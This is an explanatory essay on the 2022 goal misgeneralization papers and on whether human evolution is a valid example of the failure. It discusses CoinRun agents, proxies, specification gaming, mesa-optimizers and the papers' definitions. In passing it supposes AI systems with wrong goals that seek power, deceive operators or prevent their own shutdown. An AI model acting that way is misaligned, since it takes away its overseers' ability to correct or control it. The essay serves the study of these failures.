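# The human-evolution example in the 2022 goal misgeneralization papers

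## What are goal misgeneralization and the human-evolution example?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine-learning system, faced with a new situation, keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, named the failure and published the first clear demonstrations of it in 2021 and 2022. Before then, people who expected the failure often argued from the example of human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever led our ancestors to reproduce, but the humans it produced want many other things and regularly use contraception.

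The best-known demonstration uses a video game called CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Researchers trained an agent, a program that picks the character's moves, on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the hazards.

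Human evolution follows the same pattern. Biologists describe what natural selection favors as inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, including its effect on relatives who share them. For most of human history, an appetite for sex served fitness well. Couples who use contraception still have sex but forgo the descendants it could produce, and they do this competently, with help from the pharmaceutical industry.

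The coin agent resembles the human-evolution example, but whether it made the biological comparison unnecessary depends on which conclusions each case can support. Working that out requires a few terms.

### Training, proxies and two ways to fail

The CoinRun agent learned by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a rule chosen by the designers returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's internal settings to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In CoinRun, getting the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. The intended objective is what the designers want the agent to pursue and reward it for, which here is getting the coin. Reward shapes the agent only during training. Afterward, its settings are fixed, so it acts on whatever it has learned, and missing the coin does not change it.

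*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of how this can go wrong. An agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward, and training on that reward does not favor either one. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent that heads for doors still does what its designers wanted, while the other goes to the red objects.

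The change from red doors to blue ones is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations the agent encounters in training and those it encounters afterwards. Redness is a proxy, a feature that accompanies the intended objective during training but can occur without it later. If the training data are consistent with seeking either doors or redness, which one the agent learns to seek depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at one solution rather than another when both fit the data. A network that learns colors more readily than shapes would presumably learn to seek red.

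After a distribution shift, an agent can fail because it stops acting competently, not because it pursues a wrong goal. It might, for example, blunder about in the new mazes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this a capability generalization failure. The slides for the conference talk use the game CoinRun to illustrate both this failure and goal misgeneralization. The agent lost its skill when Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of its input image, but when they moved the coin, it kept its skill and went to the wrong place.

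The 2022 papers distinguish incompetence from competent pursuit of the wrong goal because the dangers differ. An incompetent system can cause accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can use everything it knows to bring about outcomes nobody wanted, with no obvious limit on how bad they could be.

A system's behavioral objective is the goal that best describes what it does, whether or not it represents that goal internally. Hubinger and colleagues point out that on a loose enough reading even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The description is informative only when the behavior looks like a coherent effort to achieve something. For the CoinRun agent, "reach the right-hand end" is informative because it predicts what the agent will do in levels it has never seen, but this doesn't show that the agent has anything like a wish to be on the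 right.

### When the feedback itself is wrong

Specification gaming is a more familiar worry, and the resulting behavior can look identical to goal misgeneralization. It happens when designers write a flawed reward rule and the system exploits the flaw. If the CoinRun designers had rewarded the agent for every step to the right because the coin is usually there, an agent that ran past the coin would have earned full reward, and the rule would have been at fault. In the actual experiment, the rule rewarded only reaching the coin, and the agent that ran past it earned nothing.

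Langosco and colleagues distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by how well the system scores on the reward as written. A system that games its specification scores highly, while one whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly. The other 2022 paper, by Shah, Varma and colleagues, makes the same point in its title, *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*.

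The designers made a mistake in choosing the training levels, not in writing the reward rule. They never showed the agent a level with the coin in the middle, so it did not learn to look there. Every reward the agent received was correct for what it had done, but no training level distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". A better reward rule would therefore not have helped, whereas a few training levels with the coin somewhere else might have. The difficulty for more capable systems is that designers would need to know in advance which cases to include.

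### Where the evolution example comes from

Public discussion of the evolution analogy goes back at least to 2016, according to Langosco and colleagues, who cite two texts from that year. The first is *Optimization daemons*, a page that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, wrote for the explanatory website Arbital. It argues that enough optimization pressure on a system can turn the system into an optimizer itself. Natural selection worked on DNA until the DNA specified brains that could plan. Selection favored these brains because their goals at first tracked reproductive fitness well. Then the brains began to share ideas, their abilities grew very fast, and their goals no longer tracked fitness reliably. Yudkowsky called such a product a "daemon" of the process that made it, so humans are daemons of natural selection, and he wanted AI developers to make sure their own systems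 did not produce any. He also warned that selection happening to produce creatures more humane than itself is no reason to expect the same of an AI system. The LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* entry traces a similar idea to a message by Wei Dai dated December 31, 2003. The second 2016 text, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, concerns the universal or Solomonoff prior, an idealized rule for prediction that considers every program that could have generated the data and gives simpler programs more weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later essay that credits Christiano's post with its argument, develops the worry that some of those programs contain agents with purposes of their own, who could bend the predictions to suit themselves. This argument is not about human history, but it resembles the evolution argument because in both, a search for one thing produces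 something with a different goal.

The example reached its most influential form in 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues used it to introduce the mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective it represents internally. The term replaced "daemon", which they thought misleading and too anthropomorphic. They took "mesa" from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta". In their scheme the training algorithm is a base optimizer, which may or may not produce a model that is also an optimizer. Evolution, as a base optimizer, has produced both kinds. Plants, they wrote, carry out heuristics that selection chose for them and are not trying to achieve anything. Humans pursue goals through processes in their brains, but seldom aim to spread their own genes, and may, for example, decide not to have children. In a footnote they said that they did not expect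 the analogy to survive intense scrutiny and offered it as an evocative illustration and "to some extent, an existence proof". Only the second use requires the analogy to be true in the relevant respects.

The human-evolution example thus entered the technical literature as an example of mesa-optimization, which is more specific than goal misgeneralization. A mesa-optimizer is by definition a system that searches, and human brains plan. Goal misgeneralization, as the 2022 researchers understand it, requires neither. Langosco and colleagues state that it can occur without mesa-optimization and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The coin agent may have only reflexes that happen to carry it rightward. Anyone who substitutes one case for the other therefore has to decide whether internal planning toward a represented goal, which the laboratory case need not involve,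 matters to the argument.

### The two papers and the name

Langosco and colleagues presented their paper in Baltimore at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. The six authors are Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch, Lee Sharkey, Jacob Pfau, Laurent Orseau and David Krueger, who were affiliated with Cambridge, Tübingen, Edinburgh and the AI company DeepMind. Most of them met through the AI Safety Camp, a program for people who want to do AI safety research. Their paper covers only reinforcement learning and includes a formal definition of goal misgeneralization, several game experiments and a single paragraph on evolution.

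The second paper came from Rohin Shah and six colleagues at DeepMind, who posted it as a preprint on October 4, 2022, and revised it on November 2. The revised version does not mention human evolution. An accompanying article for general readers, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), says that the failure can occur in any learning system, including a language model that picks up a task from a handful of examples. The researchers also said they would welcome work on how likely the failure is in practice, which suggests that they did not think their own examples had settled that question.

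The ICML authors first called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure", from a term that Hubinger used in 2020. The earlier name appears in the forum post of June 23, 2021 that announced the results, Koch (under the name jbkjr) and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, and again in that year's ICML listing, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Shah also wrote of "objective robustness" when he summarized the work for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field. He then proposed "goal misgeneralization", and the ICML authors adopted it to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, which means writing a faulty reward rule. They credited the term to the DeepMind paper, which was still forthcoming, so the name was in use at a major conference some months before the paper it came from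 was public.

Shah and Hubinger both advised the ICML authors throughout their project. The two papers' descriptions of the same failure in nearly the same terms are therefore poor evidence that two groups discovered it separately. The experimental results don't have this problem, because the agents' behavior didn't depend on contact between the researchers.

### Four claims an example can support

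People who argue about the evolution example are often arguing about different conclusions. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes some of the pushback against the example to this. Its author thinks it should be uncontroversial that humans do not literally optimize for genetic fitness, but much more open to argument that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include fitness. Two other claims fall between the fact that goals can diverge and the forecast that the divergence would be ruinous, one about why goals diverge and one about how often they do.

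1. The existence claim is that training on one objective can produce a system that pursues another, as training on coins produced an agent that runs to the end of the level.
2. The mechanism claim is that this happens because learners pick up proxies that are simpler or more often rewarded than the intended objective, in the way that a taste for rich food pays off at every meal while a child arrives a few times in a life, if at all.
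3. The frequency claim is that this is likely to happen in powerful AI systems, so that developers who gave a very capable assistant faultless feedback should still expect it to come out of training with some other goal.
4. The severity claim is that the result would be very harmful when it happens, as it would be if a system with the wrong goal prevented its operators from shutting it down.

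## What do the 2022 papers say about human evolution?

Langosco and colleagues give human evolution one paragraph of their ICML paper and refer back to it once, when they discuss earlier work. The DeepMind paper does not use the example. The ICML paragraph changed considerably between the June 2021 draft and the published version, and the changes are relevant to how much their argument ever depended on the example.

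### The argument around the paragraph

The paragraph on human evolution belongs to a section on the causes of goal misgeneralization, which comes before the experiments. In the 2022 text, Langosco and colleagues begin that section with two conditions they think are necessary for a goal to misgeneralize. First, the training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills. In a narrow environment, reinforcement learning tends to produce a memorized sequence of actions that fails elsewhere, which would be a failure of capability. Second, there must be a proxy that matches the intended objective in training but stops matching it afterwards. They reason that because the agent scores well in training, whatever it is pursuing must at least coincide with the reward there.

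They regard both conditions as easy to meet, since almost every real-world problem calls for varied training and complex environments commonly contain proxies. But they also write that the conditions are "by no means sufficient", because an agent could train under both and still learn the intended objective. In their view, the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect a learner to favor a proxy that uses simpler features than the intended objective does, uses features to which the network is already disposed, or is denser, meaning that the learner encounters it more often. A reward that arrives every few seconds gives a training algorithm far more feedback than one that arrives only at the end of a long task.

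"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses human evolution as an example to support its claim about mechanism, that learners pick up proxies because these are simpler or more often rewarded. Its evidence that goal misgeneralization exists comes instead from the game agents, which it presents as the first empirical demonstrations. To argue that the failure would be very harmful, the introduction draws on other work about why systems with the wrong goals might seek power or deceive their operators, and none of that argument depends on human evolution.

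### The draft of June 2021

The earlier passage was longer and more ambitious. It began with the concession that evolution is "very different from SGD". SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the basic procedure for training neural networks. It takes a small batch of data, calculates whether raising or lowering each of the network's adjustable numbers would improve the score on that batch, moves them all slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times. Evolution doesn't calculate which changes would help. Genomes vary by chance, and variants whose carriers leave more copies become more common.

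A critic who thinks evolution is a poor guide to gradient descent can dismiss the human example for that reason, but not the coin agent, because Langosco and colleagues trained their game agents by gradient descent.

After acknowledging the difference, the paper names friendship, food and love as things that people pursue although evolution selected for fitness. It uses food to show how such a proxy can stop serving fitness. An appetite for rich food was useful to people who seldom had enough of it, but it leads to obesity where rich food is cheap and always available. This is a less clear example than contraception, because much of the harm to health comes after the age at which most people have children, so the harm to fitness is smaller than the harm to the person. But circumstances did change after the goal had formed, as goal misgeneralization requires.

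The draft compared this to Keys and Chests, one of the paper's own experiments, and presented the two as the same kind of shift. In that experiment, an agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them where they were plentiful. The parallel is close, because in both cases something worth collecting became abundant and the collecting continued after it stopped being useful.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* goes on to infer that the problem will matter in complex real-world tasks. This moves from the claim that goal misgeneralization can happen towards the claim that it is likely in powerful AI systems, and the support for that second claim is thin. The human case is a single history, and the maze was designed to produce the shift. Two cases with the same structure make the mechanism easier to believe, but they don't show how often it operates.

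The discussion section of the June 2021 draft by Langosco and colleagues stated that the experiments do not prove that the failure will occur in the problems of interest. It referred readers to the section on causes, which contained the evolution passage, for arguments that the failure might occur there. The experiments had shown that the failure could happen in a trained agent, but Langosco and colleagues still relied on argument, including the evolution example, for the expectation that it would happen in the problems of interest.

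### The 2022 text

By the time of the conference the passage had shrunk to three sentences.

| Element of the passage | June 2021 draft | 2022 text |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between evolution and SGD | Explicit concession | Absent |
| Human proxies | Friendship, food, love | Food, love |
| Rich food | A proxy that comes apart, with obesity as the result | An example of a sub-goal |
| Keys and Chests | The same kind of shift | No link |
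| Complex real-world tasks | An inference that the problem will matter there | No inference from evolution |
| Singh and colleagues (2010) | No credit | Credit for the observation and the analogy |

The rest of the passage starts with the observation that people, although evolution produced them, usually care more about substitutes such as food and love than about having as many descendants as they can. This is hard to dispute as a description of human motives, but it is a little loose as biology, since inclusive genetic fitness counts relatives as well as descendants. Someone who has no children but helps to raise several nieces may be doing quite well by that measure. The imprecision matters little here, because few people are trying to maximize inclusive fitness either.

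In the next sentence, Langosco and colleagues generalize that when a goal is challenging, complex environments are "rife with proxies and sub-goals" of it, many of them denser or simpler to optimize than the goal itself. This claim is about which proxies environments contain, and it leaves open whether a given learner will adopt one as its goal, which they have just said depends on inductive bias. Humans did adopt proxies, but the 2021 draft had called the process that produced humans very different from the one used to train neural networks, a caveat that the 2022 text omits.

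The phrase "rife with proxies" also appears in the paper's introduction, which warns that if complex tasks are like that, designers could find it very difficult to foresee which goals a trained AI system will end up with. The evolution paragraph states that condition as fact. The example is most useful to the paper as the argument's only large, natural case of a complex environment full of proxies, as opposed to a small game modified to contain one.

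The short version leaves out obesity, and with it any change between the ancestral environment and the modern one. It therefore describes how proxies are learned, but not how they go wrong in new circumstances. People who care more about food than about descendants would fit the description just as well on the savanna, where caring about food may have been the best way to leave descendants.

The ICML paper, "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning", credits the reinforcement learning researchers Singh and colleagues with drawing the analogy to evolution in 2010. It also credits them with noting that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. On that view, a proxy can be an advantage, at least while it stays correlated with the true objective.

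"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" still suggests that the failure could be widespread, stating that almost every real-world problem needs a diverse training environment and that proxies are common. But it no longer draws a conclusion about real-world tasks from the human case. The 2022 discussion section also drops the earlier sentence conceding that the experiments do not prove the failure will occur in the problems of interest. Instead, it lists open questions, including which proxies agents are most likely to learn and when deep learning systems are likely to behave like agents that optimize proxies. These questions imply that the paper does not treat its experiments as having settled how often the failure happens.

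### When the passage changed, and why

The short passage appears in the July 2022 conference proceedings and, word for word, in the preprint that Langosco and colleagues revised that September. They therefore made the cuts at some point in the thirteen months before the conference. The September revision weakened the claim about their experiments, however. In the proceedings, they list among their contributions an experimental demonstration that goal misgeneralization "can be a significant issue" even when failures of capability are rare. In the revised preprint, they only "showcase" the phenomenon.

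Neither text explains the cuts, but the contribution statement gives some background. David Krueger joined the project after the first preprint, proposed the formal definition of goal misgeneralization, and made major contributions to the writing and presentation. The conference paper was thus a substantial rewrite, with new mathematics and a new experiment to test the definition. Given the rewrite and conference page limits, it is unsurprising that a discursive passage got shorter, but this doesn't explain why the concession was cut while the mention of food was kept.

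The published paragraph claims less than the draft did and also hedges less, and the texts don't support a stronger conclusion than that. Dropping the obesity case and the conclusion drawn from it was probably not a retreat from the analogy, since evolution remained the main illustration and an academic precedent was added for it. The loss of the concession doesn't show growing confidence that evolution and gradient descent are alike, because the shorter passage relies less on the comparison and so has less need of a caveat. Anyone who quotes the published paragraph as the authors' considered view of the evolution argument should know that the earlier draft stated the argument more fully and included its main weakness.

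### The analogy in the related-work section

The other mention of evolution, under the heading of mesa-optimization, is the source of the 2016 date for public discussion of the analogy. Langosco and colleagues give that date for what they call non-academic discussion, so it is compatible with the credit they give Singh and colleagues for using the analogy in 2010. According to these two references, the example comes from both research on how to choose rewards for learning agents and online argument about the dangers of AI.

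Langosco and colleagues add that the early safety discussions and the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues were about failures caused by mesa-optimization, which they treat as a separate matter. Consistent with this, their evolution paragraph mentions only what people are concerned with, not brains, planning or internal search. In 2019 the example illustrated how an optimizer can produce another optimizer with different aims. The ICML paper uses the same wording to illustrate how a difficult objective comes with easier substitutes. This conclusion is weaker, and a reader can accept it without believing that gradient descent will ever produce a system that plans.

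### The DeepMind paper

The revised version of *Goal Misgeneralization* contains the word "evolution" only in its reference list, in the title of a work about digital evolution, in which programs vary and compete inside a computer. Neither DeepMind's article for general readers nor the authors' forum post presenting the paper mentions human evolution.

Both papers demonstrate goal misgeneralization in small systems but are concerned with much more powerful ones. The ICML paper uses human evolution to help connect the two. The abstract of the DeepMind paper, *Goal Misgeneralization*, instead promises examples from deep learning systems "across a variety of domains", followed by hypothetical cases involving more capable systems. Like the evolution example, the variety suggests that the failure is not a quirk of one game. The hypothetical cases illustrate how the failure could lead to catastrophe,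 but they are not evidence that it will. Human evolution, unlike those cases, actually happened, though it differs from machine training. On the other hand, the DeepMind paper does not rely on comparing natural selection to gradient descent, so objections to that comparison do not affect it.

Shah and colleagues do not explain why they left the example out, either in the paper or in the pieces that accompanied it. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the reason, since Shah advised Langosco and colleagues, whose 2021 draft included the long version of the passage.

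## Do humans meet the papers' own definitions of goal misgeneralization?

Both 2022 papers define goal misgeneralization precisely enough to check whether a case qualifies, but neither paper applies its definition to humans. If humans do not qualify, the coin agent and the couple using contraception are examples of different things, and results about one are weak evidence about the other.

### The ICML definition

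Informally, Langosco and colleagues say an agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they use Agents and Devices, a method that one of them, Laurent Orseau, published with two colleagues in 2018.

The method compares two explanations of a system's behavior. Under one, the system is an agent, which has a goal and chooses actions that serve it. Under the other, it is a device, which responds to its inputs by a fixed rule, as a thermostat does. The formal definition then has two parts. A trained system's goal has misgeneralized if its test reward is low and if its behavior is more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. For a record of behavior τ, the two probabilities are weighted averages, or mixtures:

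$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R\in\mathcal{R}}p(R)\,p(\tau\mid R)$$

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d\in\mathcal{D}}p(d)\,p(\tau\mid d)$$

In the agent mixture, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of goals the system might have, each written as a reward function R. The weight p(R) is how plausible R is before anyone looks at the behavior, and p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce the recorded behavior τ. The device mixture has the same form, with a set $\mathcal{D}$ of possible fixed rules d in place of the goals.

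Suppose a boy finds the biscuits wherever his parents hide them. A single goal, getting biscuits, makes each of his trips probable. A fixed rule that produced the same trips would need a separate instruction for every hiding place, and such an elaborate rule starts with very little weight, so the agent sum is larger. If the boy went to the same cupboard every evening, whether or not it held anything, a simple habit would explain his trips about as well.

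Nobody can work these sums out for a person. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible weights for the possible goals and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments, although Orseau did it for a small grid, where the results correctly distinguished a wrong goal from lost skill. Still, there isn't much doubt that humans meet this half of the definition. People plan and improvise around obstacles, and a goal such as "have sex without conceiving" predicts what they will do in circumstances that none of their distant ancestors met. It is harder to say whether they meet the requirement of a low test reward.

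### The DeepMind definition

*Goal Misgeneralization*, the DeepMind paper, defines the term for any learning system, not only reinforcement learners. Shah and colleagues treat the scoring function that rates candidate systems during training as determining the intended goal. A goal has misgeneralized if, in the test setting, the system has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

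"Consistent" means that the system performs the corresponding task well as it stands. Behavior can be consistent with several goals at once.

"Capable" was harder to define. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task in some setting if someone could tune it to do the task well there much faster than they could teach it from scratch. For a language model, tuning might mean rewording the prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data. They call this definition provisional and hope others will improve on it.

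Shah and colleagues apply their definition of capability to a toy assistant that books flights for a user called Alice by weighing cost, number of stops and night travel. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In the training examples she always chooses a non-stop flight over flights with a stop, so the weights 1, −5 and 2 predict her choices equally well, but an assistant that learns those weights will later book her expensive night flights. Shah and colleagues count changing the three weights directly as "quick tuning", so the assistant is capable of booking what Alice wants, since the right weights would make it do so. It isn't capable of picking the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because none of its features records that.

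The capability requirement excludes a case that the formal ICML definition includes. A couple who try for years to have a child and cannot are plainly pursuing a goal, and their score is low, but they want what selection favors and lack only the ability to achieve it. The informal ICML version would also exclude them, because it mentions a different reward R′, but the two formal conditions don't.

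### What did the learning?

In CoinRun, the same neural network is trained and then plays the game. With humans, selection acts on a lineage, changing which genes are common over many generations, but individual people eat, court and use contraception. Each person grows from a sample of those genes and then learns a great deal more.

If the species is the trained system, the ICML definition hardly applies, because it requires something that behaves like an agent with a goal. Billions of people with rival aims do not behave like a single agent, and Langosco and colleagues say that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into their framework.

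Suppose instead that the learner is a person and the training happens during that person's lifetime. The reward then comes from the brain's own signals, such as the pleasure of eating or sex, rather than from fitness, and a couple using contraception still receives it in full. A high score on the reward as written is the mark of specification gaming, so the fault would lie in the reward built into human brains, and the best-known example of goal misgeneralization would be an example of specification gaming.

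The example holds up best on a mixed reading, in which the lineage's history is the training and the person is the trained system. The ancestral environment is the training setting and the modern world is the test setting, but the boundary between them is blurred. Langosco and colleagues fixed the coin agent's parameters before they moved the coin, whereas selection on humans has never stopped. Shah and colleagues faced the same problem with an agent that learned continuously, and they counted everything it had experienced up to a given moment as training data. By that rule, the training data for humans is every past generation and the test is the present one. A mismatch between what people want and what selection favors could then be temporary, since any gene that makes people want more children will tend to spread.

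The term "intended objective" suggests that somebody intends it, and nobody does in natural selection. Futuyma (2004), in *The Nature of Natural Selection*, calls selection "nothing more than a statistical difference in reproductive rate" and finds nothing intelligent or thoughtful in it. But the definition Shah and colleagues use doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. They distinguish the ideal objective (what the designers want), the design objective (the scoring function they actually use) and the revealed objective (the one that best describes what the system does), and they treat goal misgeneralization as a gap between the last two. The definition does require a scoring function, and reproductive success is the obvious candidate. The feedback is also correct, though almost trivially. A gene variant that leaves more copies has scored higher whatever it does, so selection cannot reward the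 wrong thing as a careless designer can.

### Is the score low?

Langosco and colleagues don't say how low the test reward has to be to count as goal misgeneralization. This hardly matters for their coin agent, which gets no reward if it misses the coin. But there are about eight billion humans, which does not look like failure to reproduce.

Commenters on Kaj Sotala's LessWrong essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) disagreed about whether humans are misaligned with genetic fitness. One argued that by the standard of fitness the human brain has been an enormous success, with possibly the fastest growth of any species ever, and that any misalignment is negligible by comparison. They added that evolution works by running huge numbers of trials, most of which must fail, so the typical person is the wrong one to examine. Another replied that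 a wrong goal may not become obvious until the environment has changed far enough, and suggested that copying minds into computers would break any remaining link between what people do and their genetic fitness. The first commenter answered that this was a prediction, while the argument from evolution is supposed to rest on history. That seems right as far as it goes, because someone who says the human case has already happened cannot also rely on a part that hasn't.

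The population figure doesn't settle the matter, because it describes the species as a whole. Biologists also often express fitness relative to a reference such as the population average, and on that scale the average person scores exactly 1 in every environment, so humanity's average could never be low. For the condition to mean anything, "low" has to mean low compared with what people could have achieved.

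Nearly every man has far lower fitness than he could have if he alone changed his behavior. A commenter called gwern pointed to sperm donors with hundreds of offspring, who have no special gift for it beyond an unusual urge to have many descendants. By gwern's estimate, a man who ignores the option forgoes well over 10,000 percent more fitness at almost no cost. Another commenter estimated that sending a donation costs about $125 and that roughly one cycle in ten leads to pregnancy, which works out to about $1,250 per pregnancy. But only so many women want donor sperm, and if every man offered it, the average man would have no more children than before. Humanity as a whole has low fitness only compared with a world in which people chose to have many more children. Fertility below the replacement rate, now common in rich countries, is some evidence of such a shortfall, though it is recent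 by evolutionary standards.

### Could a person be tuned to pursue fitness?

Humans meet the DeepMind definition only if a little tuning could get them to pursue fitness. For a person, the closest equivalent of a new prompt is an instruction or an argument, and the closest equivalent of brief extra training may be an incentive. People can already understand the goal, plan years ahead and raise children, so the tuning wouldn't have to teach them these abilities. Family size also responds to circumstances. Sotala cites *The Anthropology of Childhood* for the finding that foragers, for whom children are a burden, have fewer of them than farmers, for whom children are workers. If ordinary economic changes can raise the number of children, deliberate tuning could presumably raise it further.

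Gwern made the point that argument alone does very little. Readers of the comment learned that they could have hundreds of descendants and went on reading. It is not obvious whether such people fail the capability test. Tuning a model doesn't require its agreement, so it can separate what the model is able to do from what it tends to do. Persuasion can't do this with a person, because refusal and inability produce the same result. The more natural conclusion is that gwern's readers are capable, since they are held back only by wanting other things.

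The definition also requires behavior to be inconsistent with the intended goal, and people are a mixed case. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, 78 percent of respondents had or wanted children, and the other 22 percent did neither. Finally, behavior has to be consistent with some other goal. When Shah and colleagues chose their own examples, they looked for a non-trivial task that the system performs nearly as well as possible. Couples who use modern contraception meet that standard for the task of having sex without conceiving. A whole human life doesn't, because people pursue many aims and achieve none of them nearly perfectly. The definition therefore fits particular human behaviors, such as using contraception, better than it fits people in general.

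### Why a learner would end up with proxies

The ICML paper's account of what causes goal misgeneralization applies to humans more easily than its definition does. Our ancestors lived in many habitats, which meets the condition of varied training, and sex, food and affection for kin were all correlated with reproduction, which makes them proxies for it.

In the June 2021 draft, Langosco and colleagues listed two further influences. They expected a proxy to be more likely where the true reward is hard to predict without using the proxy, and they suggested that a larger model might be less prone to the failure because it can model the true reward better. Fitness is very hard to predict, since an animal that has just mated cannot tell how many grandchildren will follow. But the suggestion about larger models points to a difference between humans and the coin agent. The coin agent had the coin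 in view in its training levels and could in principle have learned to seek it, so its inductive bias decided between two available goals. For most of human history only the proxies were available, because no ancestral mind had the concept of a gene and selection could hardly have produced one that aimed at spreading genes.

The ICML paper's remark that a limited agent can do better by training on a proxy comes from Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), who wanted to explain why animals play and explore when this brings them no food. They separate two things that ordinary reinforcement learning runs together: the fitness F of an agent's whole life and the reward r that it learns from while it is alive. The best reward for an agent A is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

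$$r_A^*=\arg\max_{r_A\in\mathcal{R}_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P(\mathcal{E})}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r_A),E\rangle}\{F(h)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of rewards the agent could have, E is an environment drawn at random from a range of them, and h is the history of the agent's life there as it learns from reward $r_A$. The set includes a reward that rewards fitness itself, so the best reward does at least as well as that one, but only experiments can show whether it can do better.

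In the first experiment the agent lived on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step right after opening the box. Each meal added one to fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. In one version no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. An agent with the best reward function spent that time playing with the boxes, so it already knew how to reach and open them when the food arrived. It then ran back and forth between the two boxes, while an agent rewarded only for eating mostly loitered beside one and waited for it to close. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

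The second experiment limited the agent more severely. A worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and each time the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another. The agent could see a worm only from the same square, and when planning it wrongly assumed that its current view told it everything it needed to know. Singh and colleagues compared a reward for eating alone with one that also rewarded any action the agent had not recently taken in that place. They averaged the results over 200 lives of 10,000 steps.

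| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| No reward, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best found: a small weight on eating and a large one on variety | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating kept expecting food where it had found some before, and it got stuck. Rewarding variety compensated for the agent's poor model of the world, so an agent whose reward mostly ignored food ended up with far more of it.

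These experiments are weak evidence of failure because Singh and colleagues judged each reward on the same range of environments for which they had chosen it, so there was no shift from training to test. Even the late arrival of food in the boxes was part of every life the search evaluated. Within that range the proxy raised fitness, and an agent "aligned" with fitness would have starved. The experiments do support the first half of the mechanism claim, that selection can favor creatures that care about something other than fitness. They also add a reason besides density and simplicity, which is that a proxy can make up for a learner's limits.

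These proxies could stop being useful once an agent understands how the world works. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued in 2006 that an agent with a full understanding would do better wanting as many descendants as possible than wanting food and sex. Modern humans have a good deal of that understanding and still have the old wants. Singh and colleagues distinguish such wants from temporary training aids, which lose their influence as an agent learns. The 2010 paper is therefore compatible with a later failure, but showing one would have required moving the variety-loving agent into a world where variety was useless.

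### Sotala's objection

All of this assumes that evolution trained humans for fitness, and the usual argument assumes it too. Another LessWrong post, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, describes that argument as an inference from the one case we have of a process creating general intelligence.

Sotala objects that selection acts on traits, and that fitness is a number calculated afterwards to measure how strongly selection favored each trait. His example is a breeder who likes light-colored moths and starts with 100 moths, in which 60 percent of the copies of the color gene are the light variant. All the light moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. In the next generation, the light variant rises to 67.5 percent. If each breeding moth contributes 100 reproductive cells, the light variant has a fitness of 45 and the dark one 32.5. It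 would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness, because the breeder wanted light moths, and any trait the breeder wanted would have had the higher fitness.

In nature, the traits that selection favors keep changing. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, so selection favored them until the air cleared, and then it favored light moths again. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can wipe out their rivals, but once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy and selection favors bacteria that don't make it. Selection can also lower average fitness. Bushes that grow trunks take light from their neighbors, but once all of them have become trees, they shade one another and bear less fruit. On this view, there is no constant scoring function, and therefore no single goal that people could have missed.

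Sotala also denies that people have abandoned the things that selection did favor. They still want to have sex, have children and look after them. Limiting family size is not new either. Among the Ache, a foraging people of Paraguay, parents disposed of about a fifth of their children, and a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births. People have always weighed their desire for children against other desires, according to their circumstances. Sotala thinks that if the analogy with AI holds at all, it is weak evidence that trained goals persist, especially in a system trained on one goal from the start.

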